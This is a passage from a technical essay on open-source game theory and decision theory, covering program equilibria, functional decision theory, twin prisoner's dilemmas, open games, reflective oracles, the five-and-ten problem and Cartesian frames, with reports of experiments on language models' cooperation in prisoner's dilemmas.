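So far the programs have read each other in full. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* also allows partial information. If the opponent submits π, player i's program receives a belief τᵢ(π), a probability distribution over programs. This belief fully identifies the opponent's program if it puts all its weight on π, and gives no information about it if τᵢ(π) is the same for every π.

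A player has undetectable deviations if they can change their program's move without changing what the opponent sees. More precisely, for every program π they might submit, every belief μ their program might receive, and every move x, there must be a program ρ such that

- the opponent's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Take a program equilibrium with outcome (a₁, a₂), and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂. Player 1 can switch to a program that plays x but looks the same to the opponent's program, which therefore still plays a₂. Since the switch can't be profitable in equilibrium, a₁ must already be as good a reply as x. The same argument applies to player 2, so (a₁, a₂) is a Nash equilibrium.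 Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium is the outcome of a program equilibrium in which each player uses a constant program.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out mutual cooperation, because a lookalike that defects would earn 3 instead of 2. The theorem gives a condition under which changing the program changes only the move. The unilateral deviations of ordinary game theory are the program changes that the opponent can't detect. CliqueBot and DUPOC can sustain cooperation because they detect when the opponent is replaced by a program that defects.

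The paper also computes equilibria for a set of eight programs, using slightly different payoffs. It measures transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. In one series, each program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80 per cent probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it could identify that opponent. Every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48.

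### Functional decision theory

A functional decision theorist keeps the program fixed and varies its output. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that other systems may also compute. The agent asks which output would have the best results, supposing in each case that every copy and every accurate prediction would match. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly.

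In Newcomb's problem, a functional decision theorist takes one box because the prediction changes with the output of the agent's decision function. An evidential decision theorist also takes one box, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. The gene doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so a functional decision theorist holds the gene fixed and smokes.

Write F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function on input x, and V for the payoff. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

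E[V | do(F(x) = a)].

The formula is written as an intervention on F(x), where causal decision theory intervenes on the physical action. But F(x) has only one possible value, and setting it to another contradicts arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory needs logical counterfactuals, and call the lack of a satisfactory account of them its main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on F(x), and leave open how it could get one. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn these dependencies from observation and experiment.

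Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists have a similar problem, because a deterministic agent can take only one physical action. The parallel is imperfect, because overwriting a machine's output involves no contradiction.

They also consider a variant, FDT′, that varies the program. It evaluates how well it would do with each of a list of other decision functions and imitates the best one. They reject it because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has studied d, the function the agent actually uses. To imagine using another function f, the agent has to imagine that the predictor treats d as if d behaved like f, which again gives d an output it doesn't have.

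This objection holds for an agent standing in front of the boxes, but not for a designer who installs the program before the predictor reads it. If the designer installs f, the predictor reads f, so no function has to change its value.

### The designer's choice and the running program

Comparing programs works best when someone actually chooses the code. Every alternative is then consistent, even if every program is deterministic, and cooperation can be an equilibrium under the usual rule for unilateral deviations. Experiments can also measure how well the programs perform. MacDermott and colleagues suggest assigning decision rules at random to similar agents and recording their results. No such experiment could show what would follow if a function had a different value.

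But knowing what each program would earn isn't always enough to determine what a move would earn. Suppose DIMCID has defected against DUPOC, and we ask what it would have earned by cooperating. "Always cooperate" and CUPOD both return C against DUPOC, but the first earns 2 and the second earns 0. The answer depends on which program we put in DIMCID's place, and DIMCID's code doesn't determine that choice.

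A program already running has a further problem, because it didn't choose its code. Suppose a CliqueBot has just recognised its copy, and we ask what it would get by defecting. If its designer had submitted a program that defects, the other CliqueBot would have defected too, and the payoff would be 1. If something overwrote its move after the other program had read its code, the payoff would be 3. Supposing that the same code returns D on this input leads to a contradiction again. The designer needs only the first answer. CliqueBot doesn't use any of them, since it follows a fixed rule and never compares its moves.

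An agent that does compare its moves may disagree with its designer. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for 1,000 dollars on arrival. The driver predicts with 99 per cent accuracy whether the person will pay, and leaves them behind if the prediction is no, which is as bad for them as losing a million dollars. A designer would install a program that pays, since its expected loss is 10,990 dollars, compared with 990,000 for a program that refuses. But once the agent has reached the city, paying costs it 1,000 dollars and gains it nothing.

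Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should pay, because it should do what it would have committed itself to doing. A designer can build that rule into the agent's code. But to follow the rule, the agent has to work out what would have happened if its own decision function had returned "refuse". For an agent that pays, this is a logical counterfactual.

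## What stays fixed when the agent has copies

Suppose two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma. Both are deterministic and receive the same input, so their moves always match. They get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. To check whether either program would gain by deviating alone from mutual cooperation, we ask what it would get by defecting while the other cooperated. The payoff table gives 3, but no run of the shared program can produce that pair of moves.

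According to Demski and Garrabrant, what stays fixed in the twin prisoner's dilemma depends on where the agent draws the boundary around itself, since it could see itself as controlling both copies' actions or only its own. Compositional game theory can represent either boundary.

### One strategy wire or two

Capucci describes a game in which the first player moves, then the second, then the first again. A single strategy decides both of the first player's moves, so the diagram copies that player's strategy wire to two places. Capucci doesn't apply this construction to identical programs, but the twin case follows from the same definitions.

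Let s be a program's strategy, either C or D, and let u take a pair of moves to the pair of payoffs. The two candidate diagrams are:

```
one wire:                          two wires:

         ┌── move 1 ──┐            s ── move 1 ──┐
   s ────●            ├──[ u ]                   ├──[ u ]
         └── move 2 ──┘            t ── move 2 ──┘
```

In the one-wire diagram, the copying map sends s to (s, s). Sending the payoff function back through this map gives the player

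s ↦ u(s, s), which sends C to (2, 2) and D to (1, 1).

Whichever twin's payoff we maximise, the answer is C. Cooperation is the only acceptable strategy and so the only equilibrium.

In the two-wire diagram, the payoff function first passes through the Nashator, which holds the other player's strategy at its current value t̄. The first twin receives

s ↦ u(s, t̄).

As in the ordinary game, one twin does better by defecting whatever t̄ is. The other twin does too, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

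The twins' moves match at both equilibria, so both diagrams are consistent with the twins running the same code. The diagrams differ only in the alternatives they include. The formalism can express either one, and the modeller chooses between them by drawing one wire or two.

A modeller could also copy the strategy on the way forward but split the payoff function on the way back. The moves would then always match, but at mutual cooperation the program would still receive the value 3 for defecting alone. Capucci's construction doesn't produce this hybrid, because it sends the payoff function back through the copy before the Nashator separates the players. Splitting first produces two functions where the copied wire takes one, so the modeller would have to discard one or add a rule for combining them.

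Copying the wire leads to cooperation only if the twins can't tell themselves apart. If one copy reads the label 1 and the other reads 2, a strategy becomes a function from labels to moves. The first copy would get 3 from the program "defect on 1, cooperate on 2", and the second would prefer the reverse. Each of these programs has an average payoff of 1.5 over the two labels, compared with 1 for "always defect" and 2 for "always cooperate". "Always cooperate" is therefore again the best program on average, but a copy that has already read its label has a reason to reject that average.

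### A player who forgets

Game theorists face a similar question when a player has an imperfect memory. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver who reaches the second of two motorway exits can't remember whether they have passed the first. The two exits belong to one information set, a group of decision points that the player can't distinguish. In Capucci and colleagues' translation of game trees, the definition of a strategy guarantees the same choice at every decision point in an information set.

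*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) discusses whether a player who considers deviating should assume they would deviate at every point in the set or only once. It associates the first assumption with evidential decision theory and the second with causal decision theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the full causal rule, under which the player takes the new action now, follows the old strategy otherwise, and averages over the points where they might be.

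The two assumptions agree more often than the twin case suggests. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, every Nash equilibrium passes both tests. For example, suppose a single forgetful player makes both moves in the prisoner's dilemma but receives only Row's payoff. Cooperating twice earns 2. Switching both moves to D earns 1. Switching only one earns 3 if it is Row's move and 0 if it is Column's, which averages 1.5. Cooperation passes both tests because neither change earns more than 2 on average.

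The twins disagree with this player because each has its own payoff. A twin that defects alone always gets the 3, and the other twin gets the 0. The two kinds of deviation therefore conflict in this game only if the copies share a strategy and have separate interests.

*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) relays an argument for the one-time deviation by Aumann and others, who say that a forgetful player can't choose the action at every exit simultaneously, because after deviating once they will forget that they did. This argument is good if a deviation is an isolated slip or whim. It is weaker for a deterministic program that receives the same input at both exits, since any reasoning that makes it deviate at one will make it deviate at the other.

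### Which variable each method changes

Causal diagrams can show the same choice more precisely if they include the rules behind the players' moves. The lower level of a mechanised causal graph contains ordinary variables, such as moves and payoffs. Each of these also has a parent on the upper level that sets its mechanism. Hammond and colleagues call this parent a decision-rule variable if it belongs to a decision and a parameter variable otherwise.

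*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) uses these graphs to define a player as absent-minded if one decision-rule variable has arrows to more than one decision. This is the causal counterpart of a copied strategy wire.

MacDermott and colleagues draw the twin prisoner's dilemma in two ways, leaving out the parameter variables:

```
physical model:

                 ┌──▶ own rule ─────▶ own move ─────┐
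  source code ───┤                                  ├──▶ payoff
                 └──▶ twin's rule ──▶ twin's move ──┘

logical-causal model:

  own rule ──┬──────────────────────▶ own move ─────┐
             │                                      ├──▶ payoff
             └──▶ twin's rule ──────▶ twin's move ──┘
```

In the physical model, a compiler turns the same source code into a separate rule on each machine, so changing one machine's rule doesn't change the other's. In the logical-causal model, changing the rule means changing what the source code compiles to everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too.

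The table gives the resulting payoffs when both twins currently cooperate. The last three rows extend the analysis to designers who choose source code. If each twin has its own designer, there are two source-code variables instead of one.

| Method | What changes | Payoff from C | Payoff from D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the action | Own move | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| Intervention on the rule, physical model | Own compiled rule | 2 | 3 | Defect |
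| Intervention on the shared computation | Own rule, and the twin's with it | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Conditioning, own move still uncertain | Beliefs about both moves | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Conditioning, own move already certain | Nothing | 2 | undefined | None |
| Program choice, one designer for both | The shared source code | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Program choice, two designers, programs that ignore each other's code | One twin's source code | 2 | 3 | Defect |
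| Program choice, two designers, both using CliqueBot | One twin's source code | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

The second and third rows both show interventions on a rule, but the results are opposite because only the logical-causal model has an arrow from the agent's rule to its twin's. That arrow produces cooperation, not the move from actions to rules. Functional decision theory, which varies the output of a computation wherever it occurs, needs the arrow.

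Conditioning works in either graph because an effect is evidence about its cause. The agent's move is evidence about its rule, the rule is evidence about the source code, and the source code determines the twin's move. MacDermott and colleagues make this possible by stipulating that the agent can find out what its policy does only by deciding. If the agent already knew what its policy does, the fifth row would apply.

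In the last row, defecting earns less because CliqueBot reads the other program's code and reacts to the change. This is an ordinary causal process, and it is absent from the graphs above, where the twins don't read each other's code.

### Agents that are only partly alike

If two programs share most of their code or training but aren't identical, there is no single wire to copy. *Cheating Death in Damascus* extends the functional argument to an opponent running "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm, and assumes that the opponent's output would change in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" over another should fall sharply as the two become less similar, but they don't know how to make this precise.

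Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose a simple formula. Suppose all players currently use the strategy s̄, and one considers switching to x. With probability b, another player would make the same switch, and otherwise that player would stay with s̄. For two players, the deviator faces

k(x) = b u(x, x) + (1 − b) u(x, s̄),

where u is now the deviator's own payoff. This is a weighted average of the one-wire and two-wire functions. A common strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch raises its user's payoff. At b = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players must use the best strategy they could all share.

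From mutual cooperation, defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is below 2 when b is above 1/2. From mutual defection, cooperating is worth 2b, which is above 1 under the same condition. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only b-similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2.

In this game, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other player cooperates. Cooperating is therefore better for the player if it raises the other's chance of cooperating by more than 1/2. This threshold agrees with the earlier calculation for conditioning, which required the players' moves to match with probability above 3/4. When moves match with probability 3/4, switching from D to C raises the other's chance of cooperating from 1/4 to 3/4, an increase of exactly 1/2.

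Similarity has less effect in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that a player at a b-similarity equilibrium falls short of the best shared strategy by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the game's payoff range, where n is the number of players. At b = 0.9, this limit is 10 per cent for two players and about 61 per cent for ten. For b between 0 and 1, some games have no such equilibrium.

Kundu and colleagues also had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, telling each model, as a percentage, how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and never at 100 per cent.

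The models' written reasoning helps explain the variation. Some treated the other player as independent and defected. Others took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and most of these assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperation then has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50 per cent. A few assumed that it would otherwise make the opposite move, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. The score didn't specify what the other player would otherwise do, so the models had to make an assumption.

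*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* instead treats partial similarity as a matter of which programs the designers choose. Each designer submits a threshold, and each program cooperates if the difference between the thresholds, plus random noise, is no higher than its own threshold. Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and both thresholds are 1, so both programs always cooperate. If one designer lowers their threshold to 0.9, their program cooperates with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.9. The designer's expected payoff is 1 − 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 = 2, the same as before, so they gain nothing from the change.

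This equilibrium needs only unilateral deviations, because a designer who changes a program also changes the signal that the other program receives. In Kundu and colleagues' game, the score stays the same whatever the agent does. They accept that a causal decision theorist who sees similarity as mere correlation would defect at any score.

### What evidence could decide between one wire and two

Watching the twins play can't distinguish between MacDermott and colleagues' two graphs, because both predict that the moves will always match. If an experimenter overwrote one twin's move, the other twin's move would stay the same. If the experimenter instead edited the source code before copying it to the two machines, both moves might change. Each experiment shows the effects of one kind of change, but neither shows which kind a running program should use to work out what would happen if it defected.

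Similarity scores have a related weakness. The number b is the probability that the other player would deviate if this one did, but at an equilibrium neither deviates, so their observed agreement doesn't determine b. Two programs could give the same answer to every question in a test because they share a module, or because two people independently wrote programs that always cooperate. The agreement rate is 100 per cent in both cases, but replacing the shared module would change both programs, while replacing one of the independently written programs would not change the other.

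Language models don't always take into account where a similarity score comes from. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only two recognised it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated at 100 per cent. Models that judged each other's similarity from answers and explanations also gave high ratings on a hard knowledge test where their answers often differed. They earned an average of about 1.62 in the games that followed, compared with 1.02 when the score measured actual agreement.

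There is better evidence that models respond to correlation and not just to a familiar name. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, found that agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They explain this as similarity inference, in which an agent treats its own deliberation as evidence about a partner that behaves like it. These findings describe how models draw the wires but don't establish that they draw them correctly.

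One could try to settle the question by asking whether two machines run the same algorithm. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that there is no fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical process implements. The post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* discusses two calculators that are identical except that one reverses the sign of every answer. It counts them as running the same algorithm because knowing one's output helps you work out the other's.

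That test detects dependence, which can exist without similarity. Suppose a program's opponent runs the same code and then reverses the result. Each move determines the other, so a single wire is appropriate, but one branch now passes through a box that swaps C and D. The program receives the function s ↦ u(s, not s), which gives it 0 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects.

The post also concedes that the test works only when the programs are hard enough to run that knowing one output makes the other easier to find. An agent still working out its move can pass the test with its twin. Once it knows both outputs, neither helps it find the other, so the two fail the test even though their programs are as similar as before.

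## Whether an agent inside the model can compute its own alternatives

The twins' alternatives depended on whether the modeler drew one wire or two. The modeler also drew the arrow from action to payoff in the causal model, chose the prior that kept both options open in Newcomb's problem, and decided which programs a designer could submit. An agent inside the diagram cannot rely on the modeler, so its own reasoning has to produce the function k that a selection function takes as input.

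*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* argues that an outside observer can ask which decision maximises utility and consider agents of any kind. An agent that knows its own source code has to ask which decision maximises utility *for a utility maximiser*, because its goals limit what kind of agent it could be. In the five-and-ten problem, the observer can compare a program that takes $5 with one that takes $10. Only the second is a utility maximiser, so an agent that searches only among maximisers finds one option and no alternative to compare it with.

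### Why wires bend only one way

Suppose the agent's reasoning is a box in an open game, and that it uses a prediction of something later in the game. The prediction has to reach the agent before it moves. Open games exclude the most obvious way of drawing this:

```
allowed:                not allowed:

  ──▶──┐                    ┌──▶──
       │                    │
  ──◀──┘                    └──◀──
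```

Ghani and colleagues call the piece on the left a counit. It takes a forward value, such as the output of a payoff box, and returns it as the result that an earlier player was reasoning about. The piece on the right would turn a backward value into a forward one, so a player could observe the result of its move before making it.

The second piece cannot be an open game, because its play function would have to output whatever value r arrives on the backward wire, and a play function takes only a strategy and an observation. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* suggests that this restriction exists to prevent loops. Ghani and colleagues say that it reflects an asymmetry in game theory between looking forward and looking back. The restriction also makes games easy to compose. Since forward values never depend on backward ones, we can compute all the forward values first and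 use them to compute the backward ones, without solving any equations.

### Loops of mutual prediction

Two players can choose without seeing each other's move, or either one can see the other's move and respond. Open games represent all three cases. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* adds a fourth, in which each player tries to respond to the other's move. This requires a pair of moves that satisfies both players' rules at once:

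| Row's rule | Column's rule | Consistent pairs of moves |
|---|---|---|
| copy Column | always cooperate | (C, C) |
| copy Column | copy Row | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| copy Column | do the opposite of Row | none |

A Nash equilibrium is also a fixed point, but it requires only that neither player would want to change after learning the other's move. A loop also requires each player to have used the other's move to choose its own.

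The post proposes adding to the game a module that predicts what a program will do. The module receives the program, the program's input and a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. It returns an error message or a proof that the program gives one of those outputs. The list matters because a loop can have several solutions, as in the second row, and each comes true if both players expect it. This is why CUPOD, which looks only for proofs of defection, defects against its own copy. The post concludes that an agent's goals and beliefs can't be entirely separate components, since the module needs a preference order to determine which self-fulfilling prediction to look for.

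When a loop has no solution, a sound proof search finds nothing. The post's example is ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates and otherwise cooperates. When it plays its own copy, a proof that the copy cooperates would make both defect, so no such proof exists and both cooperate. "ContrarianBot cooperates with its copy" is therefore true but unprovable in the proof system the program uses.

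We can also work out the third row by pairing FairBot with ContrarianBot. FairBot needs a proof that ContrarianBot cooperates, that is, a proof that "FairBot cooperates" is unprovable. A consistent system can't prove any sentence unprovable, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects. Since FairBot defects, ContrarianBot can't prove that FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates. Both programs have definite moves, although neither proved what the other would do.

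A reflective oracle could replace the proof search. It can answer whether a program returns 1 with probability above p, even if that program calls the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program calls the oracle to check whether it will itself return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

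- If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, a contradiction again.
- The only consistent value is q = 1/2.

The oracle handles an unstable loop by tossing a coin. Anyone else who asks the same question gets a separate toss, which carries no information about what the program returns on a given run. The program is also no longer a deterministic agent, because its code and input don't fix its action.

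Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to let idealised agents predict each other consistently. This consistency covers the moves that the agents make, but their alternatives still depend on the prior.

### Categories with feedback

Ghani and colleagues point to a different way of allowing loops. In an ordinary open game, the play function has the type Σ × X → Y. In a more symmetrical game it would be

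play : Σ × X × R → Y,

so that a move could depend on the result that comes back. Connecting two such games creates a circle, because G's move depends on H's result and H's result depends on G's move. Solving it takes a trace, an operation that feeds a box's output back into its own input. Ghani and colleagues note that ordinary open games compose in the same way as these symmetrical ones whenever both exist. They take this as a sign that a more symmetrical theory with computable strategies may be possible.

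The only direct follow-up appears to be by one of the same authors. *The game semantics of game theory* (Hedges, 2019) builds a category of open games in which wires bend both ways. Ordinary sets don't support this, because a loop needs a fixed point and a function that swaps a and b has none. Hedges therefore adds a value ⊥, which means "no answer yet", and restricts strategies to functions that a computation could carry out. Such a function may return ⊥ until it has enough input, but further input can't change an answer it has already given. To solve a loop, we start every wire at ⊥ and apply the functions repeatedly until nothing changes, which gives the least fixed point.

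Hedges analyzes a version of matching pennies in which each player's strategy responds to the other's move. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and both players prefer any finished game to one that never ends.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | Moves | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a | always b | a, b | no, Player 1 would switch |
| copy | always a | a, a | yes |
| always a | do the opposite | a, b | yes |
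| copy | do the opposite | ⊥, ⊥ | no, both would switch |

Unlike the ordinary game, this one has equilibria without randomisation, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. If both try to respond, each waits for the other and the game deadlocks.

The same thing happens when both players copy. The pairs (a, a) and (b, b) are both consistent, but the calculation starts at ⊥ and never leaves it. The three ways of handling loops therefore give different results, even for a loop that has solutions:

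| Loop | Proof search | Reflective oracle | Least fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| each copies the other | both cooperate | both cooperate, both defect or both toss coins | deadlock |
| one copies, the other does the opposite | the copier defects, the other cooperates | both toss coins | deadlock |

For the proof-search column, FairBot is the copier and ContrarianBot does the opposite.

Hedges's rules also prevent mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For Row to be content with cooperating, Column's strategy must cooperate if Row cooperates but not if Row defects. Column then has to read Row's move before answering, because a strategy that answers without reading its input gives the same answer to every input. By the same argument, Row has to read Column's move before answering. So each waits for the other, and neither cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate because each acts on a proof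 about the other, without waiting for the other's output.

In Hedges's category, a future action can affect a past observation, but the players' alternatives still come from the diagram. Player 1 compares U₁(x, τ(x)) for each move x, where τ is Player 2's strategy and U₁ is a payoff function that the modeller supplies.

### A box that reads the whole diagram

There seems to be no published categorical treatment of the five-and-ten problem. The existing accounts use logic and probability, and Hedges's paper on loops doesn't discuss it. The definitions above are enough to draw one, however:

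```
[ text ]──[ reasoner ]── k ──[ argmax ]── A ──[ U ]── payoff
```

The text describes every box in the diagram, including the reasoner, and how the boxes connect. The text is an ordinary constant on a forward wire, so the diagram needs no illegal bend. The reasoner reads the text and outputs a payoff for each bill.

The reasoner has no trouble finding k(5). To find k(10), it might take the whole text as premises, including the box that sets A, then add the assumption A = 10 and look for a proof of what U returns. If it uses the proof search from the original problem, it can show that finding the spurious proof would make it take the five, and by Löb's theorem that proof exists. The error therefore comes from computing k(10) with the reasoner's own box still among the premises.

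The reasoner could instead delete from the text everything that feeds the wire A, then run what remains with A set to each bill. This is the Do-query from causal modelling, carried out by the agent itself. It gives k(5) = 5 and k(10) = 10, so the agent takes the ten. An agent inside the model can compute its own alternatives in this case, as long as the text marks which wire the agent controls.

With copies, the text may not settle which boxes to delete. The twins' shared program is a deterministic box with no input, so by the equation that defines determinism, these two diagrams represent the same process:

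```
               ┌── move 1            [ program ]── move 1
[ program ]────●                =
               └── move 2            [ program ]── move 2
```

Suppose the program cooperates and we replace one program box with the constant D. The left diagram then gives (D, D) and the right one gives (D, C), so the first twin gets 1 for defecting in the left diagram and 3 in the right. The rules for string diagrams let us exchange the two diagrams before we replace the box, but doing so changes the payoff. The agent therefore needs to know which diagram to use as well as which process it belongs to. A causal modeller specifies the diagram by listing the mechanisms. If the agent has only a long universe program that calls its code in several places, it has to choose the mechanisms itself.

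A reflective oracle doesn't remove the need for outside help either. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* considers an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) by constructing all possible worlds and conditioning on each action. Every one of those worlds contains a running copy of the agent, which is also constructing all possible worlds, so the calculation never ends. An oracle can stop the regress by selecting a fixed point, but it may return anything when asked to condition on an event of probability zero. That leaves two kinds of solution:

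| What the agent does | Oracle's value for the five | Oracle's value for the ten | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always takes the five | 5 | arbitrary, for example 0 | yes |
| always takes the ten | arbitrary, for example 0 | 10 | yes |
| sometimes takes each | 5 | 10 | no, it would always take the ten |

The first row is fragile because the oracle has to value the ten at 10 if the agent takes it with any positive probability. This makes it possible to design a version of the agent that always takes the ten. The repair works here because the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, not on how the small probability arises. In Newcomb's problem, how it arises can change the payoff, which is why the earlier limits were 11 dollars and 1 dollar.

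*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes the same difficulty for agents that learn how they are embedded in their environment and then condition on their own actions.

### Who draws the line around the agent

Cartesian frames, the calculus of options by Garrabrant and colleagues, make the division between agent and environment explicit. A frame over a set of possible worlds W has a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function

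A × E → W.

We can write a frame as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. We can describe the same worlds with many frames. For the twins, one frame has two rows and two columns and includes all four pairs of moves. Another treats the shared program as the agent, so it has two rows and one column and includes only (C, C) and (D, D). If we also hold the program's output fixed, the frame has a single row.

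The theory provides ways to compare these frames and to convert one into another, for example by moving a choice from the agent to the environment or by splitting a team into its members. It doesn't determine which frame we should use for a given piece of hardware. The person who writes the matrix chooses the frame, and that choice determines what the agent could have done.

One theorem about Cartesian frames bears directly on self-knowledge. An agent controls a fact if it has one option that guarantees the fact and another that rules it out. It observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. As long as E isn't empty, no agent can both control and observe the same fact, because it would then have an option that makes the fact false if it is true and true if it is false.

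In a frame where the agent controls which bill it takes, it therefore can't also observe which one it will take. No single frame can represent the agent with the spurious proof, because that agent has both its options and a proof of which one it will choose. In the frame with a single row, the agent counts as observing everything but controls nothing. So whoever picks the frame decides whether it represents the agent's options or its complete self-knowledge.

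### Alternatives that exist only in a model

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to know what would really have happened. Every agent inside the world uses a model that is smaller than the world and so leaves things out. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* compares such models to a street map, which omits potholes and building fronts but still gives reliable distances, even for routes that nobody drives. Similarly, an agent's model can include the values of the five and the ten, 5 and 10, while leaving out the process that selects a bill. Either action is then consistent with the model.

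This view explains how people manage, and it fits the earlier point that determinism alone doesn't interfere with deliberation. The world contains one action, the agent's model contains two, and the agent uses the model to choose. Once it has chosen, there is no further fact about the other action for a theory of logical counterfactuals to describe.

Linear logic can express this idea precisely, and is perhaps the closest existing tool to a categorical treatment of the problem. In linear logic, a proof uses up its assumptions, much as a purchase uses up money. Give the agent one token called Start and two rules:

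Start → $5

Start → $10

The agent can build a proof with either rule, but not with both, because applying either one uses up the token. Once it has taken a bill, another rule lets it conclude that its program returns that choice. So the agent learns its program's output by acting, and both options stay open until then.

The reply is that the argument now depends on the agent not knowing what it will do, so something has to keep it from finding out. If the program always halts within a fixed number of steps, an agent with enough time could run it first and then take the other bill, which would make the rules inconsistent. An agent that pursues the highest payoff it can prove is partly protected, because if it became certain of taking the five, it could prove any payoff for the ten and would take the ten. It could therefore never be correctly certain of taking the five. This is nearly the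 same as Nesov's rule of defying any proof about one's own action.

Randomising to keep the agent uncertain has the same drawback as the security guard's experiment with theft. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a similar example with agents that use logical inductors, computable systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Suppose such an agent is cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with an imitator of similar power. The imitator can't foresee a random defection, so the agent learns that defecting gives a higher payoff. Once the agent defects deliberately, the imitator defects too.

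A model also needs some standard of accuracy for the actions the agent rejects. A driver can check a street map by taking an unfamiliar route, but an agent that always takes the five cannot check the value it assigns to the ten in this way. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* requires counterfactual queries on the map to correspond to counterfactuals in the territory, so the territory must contain counterfactuals. It also requires the agent to recognise its own computations in the territory.

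A map can change the territory it describes. The post gives the example of a traffic map whose recommended routes fill up because people follow them, and suggests that the map-maker randomise, as in a mixed-strategy equilibrium. A commenter replies that ordinary uncertainty may differ fundamentally from randomness that exists only because the outcome depends on the prediction. The commenter also considers reflective oracles basically unrealistic, and says that logical inductors, though computable, don't yet have good properties for making decisions.

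The post leaves the treatment of copies to a later decision theory. But a twin can't use its model to compute what defecting would earn without specifying whether "my action" refers to one computer's output or both.
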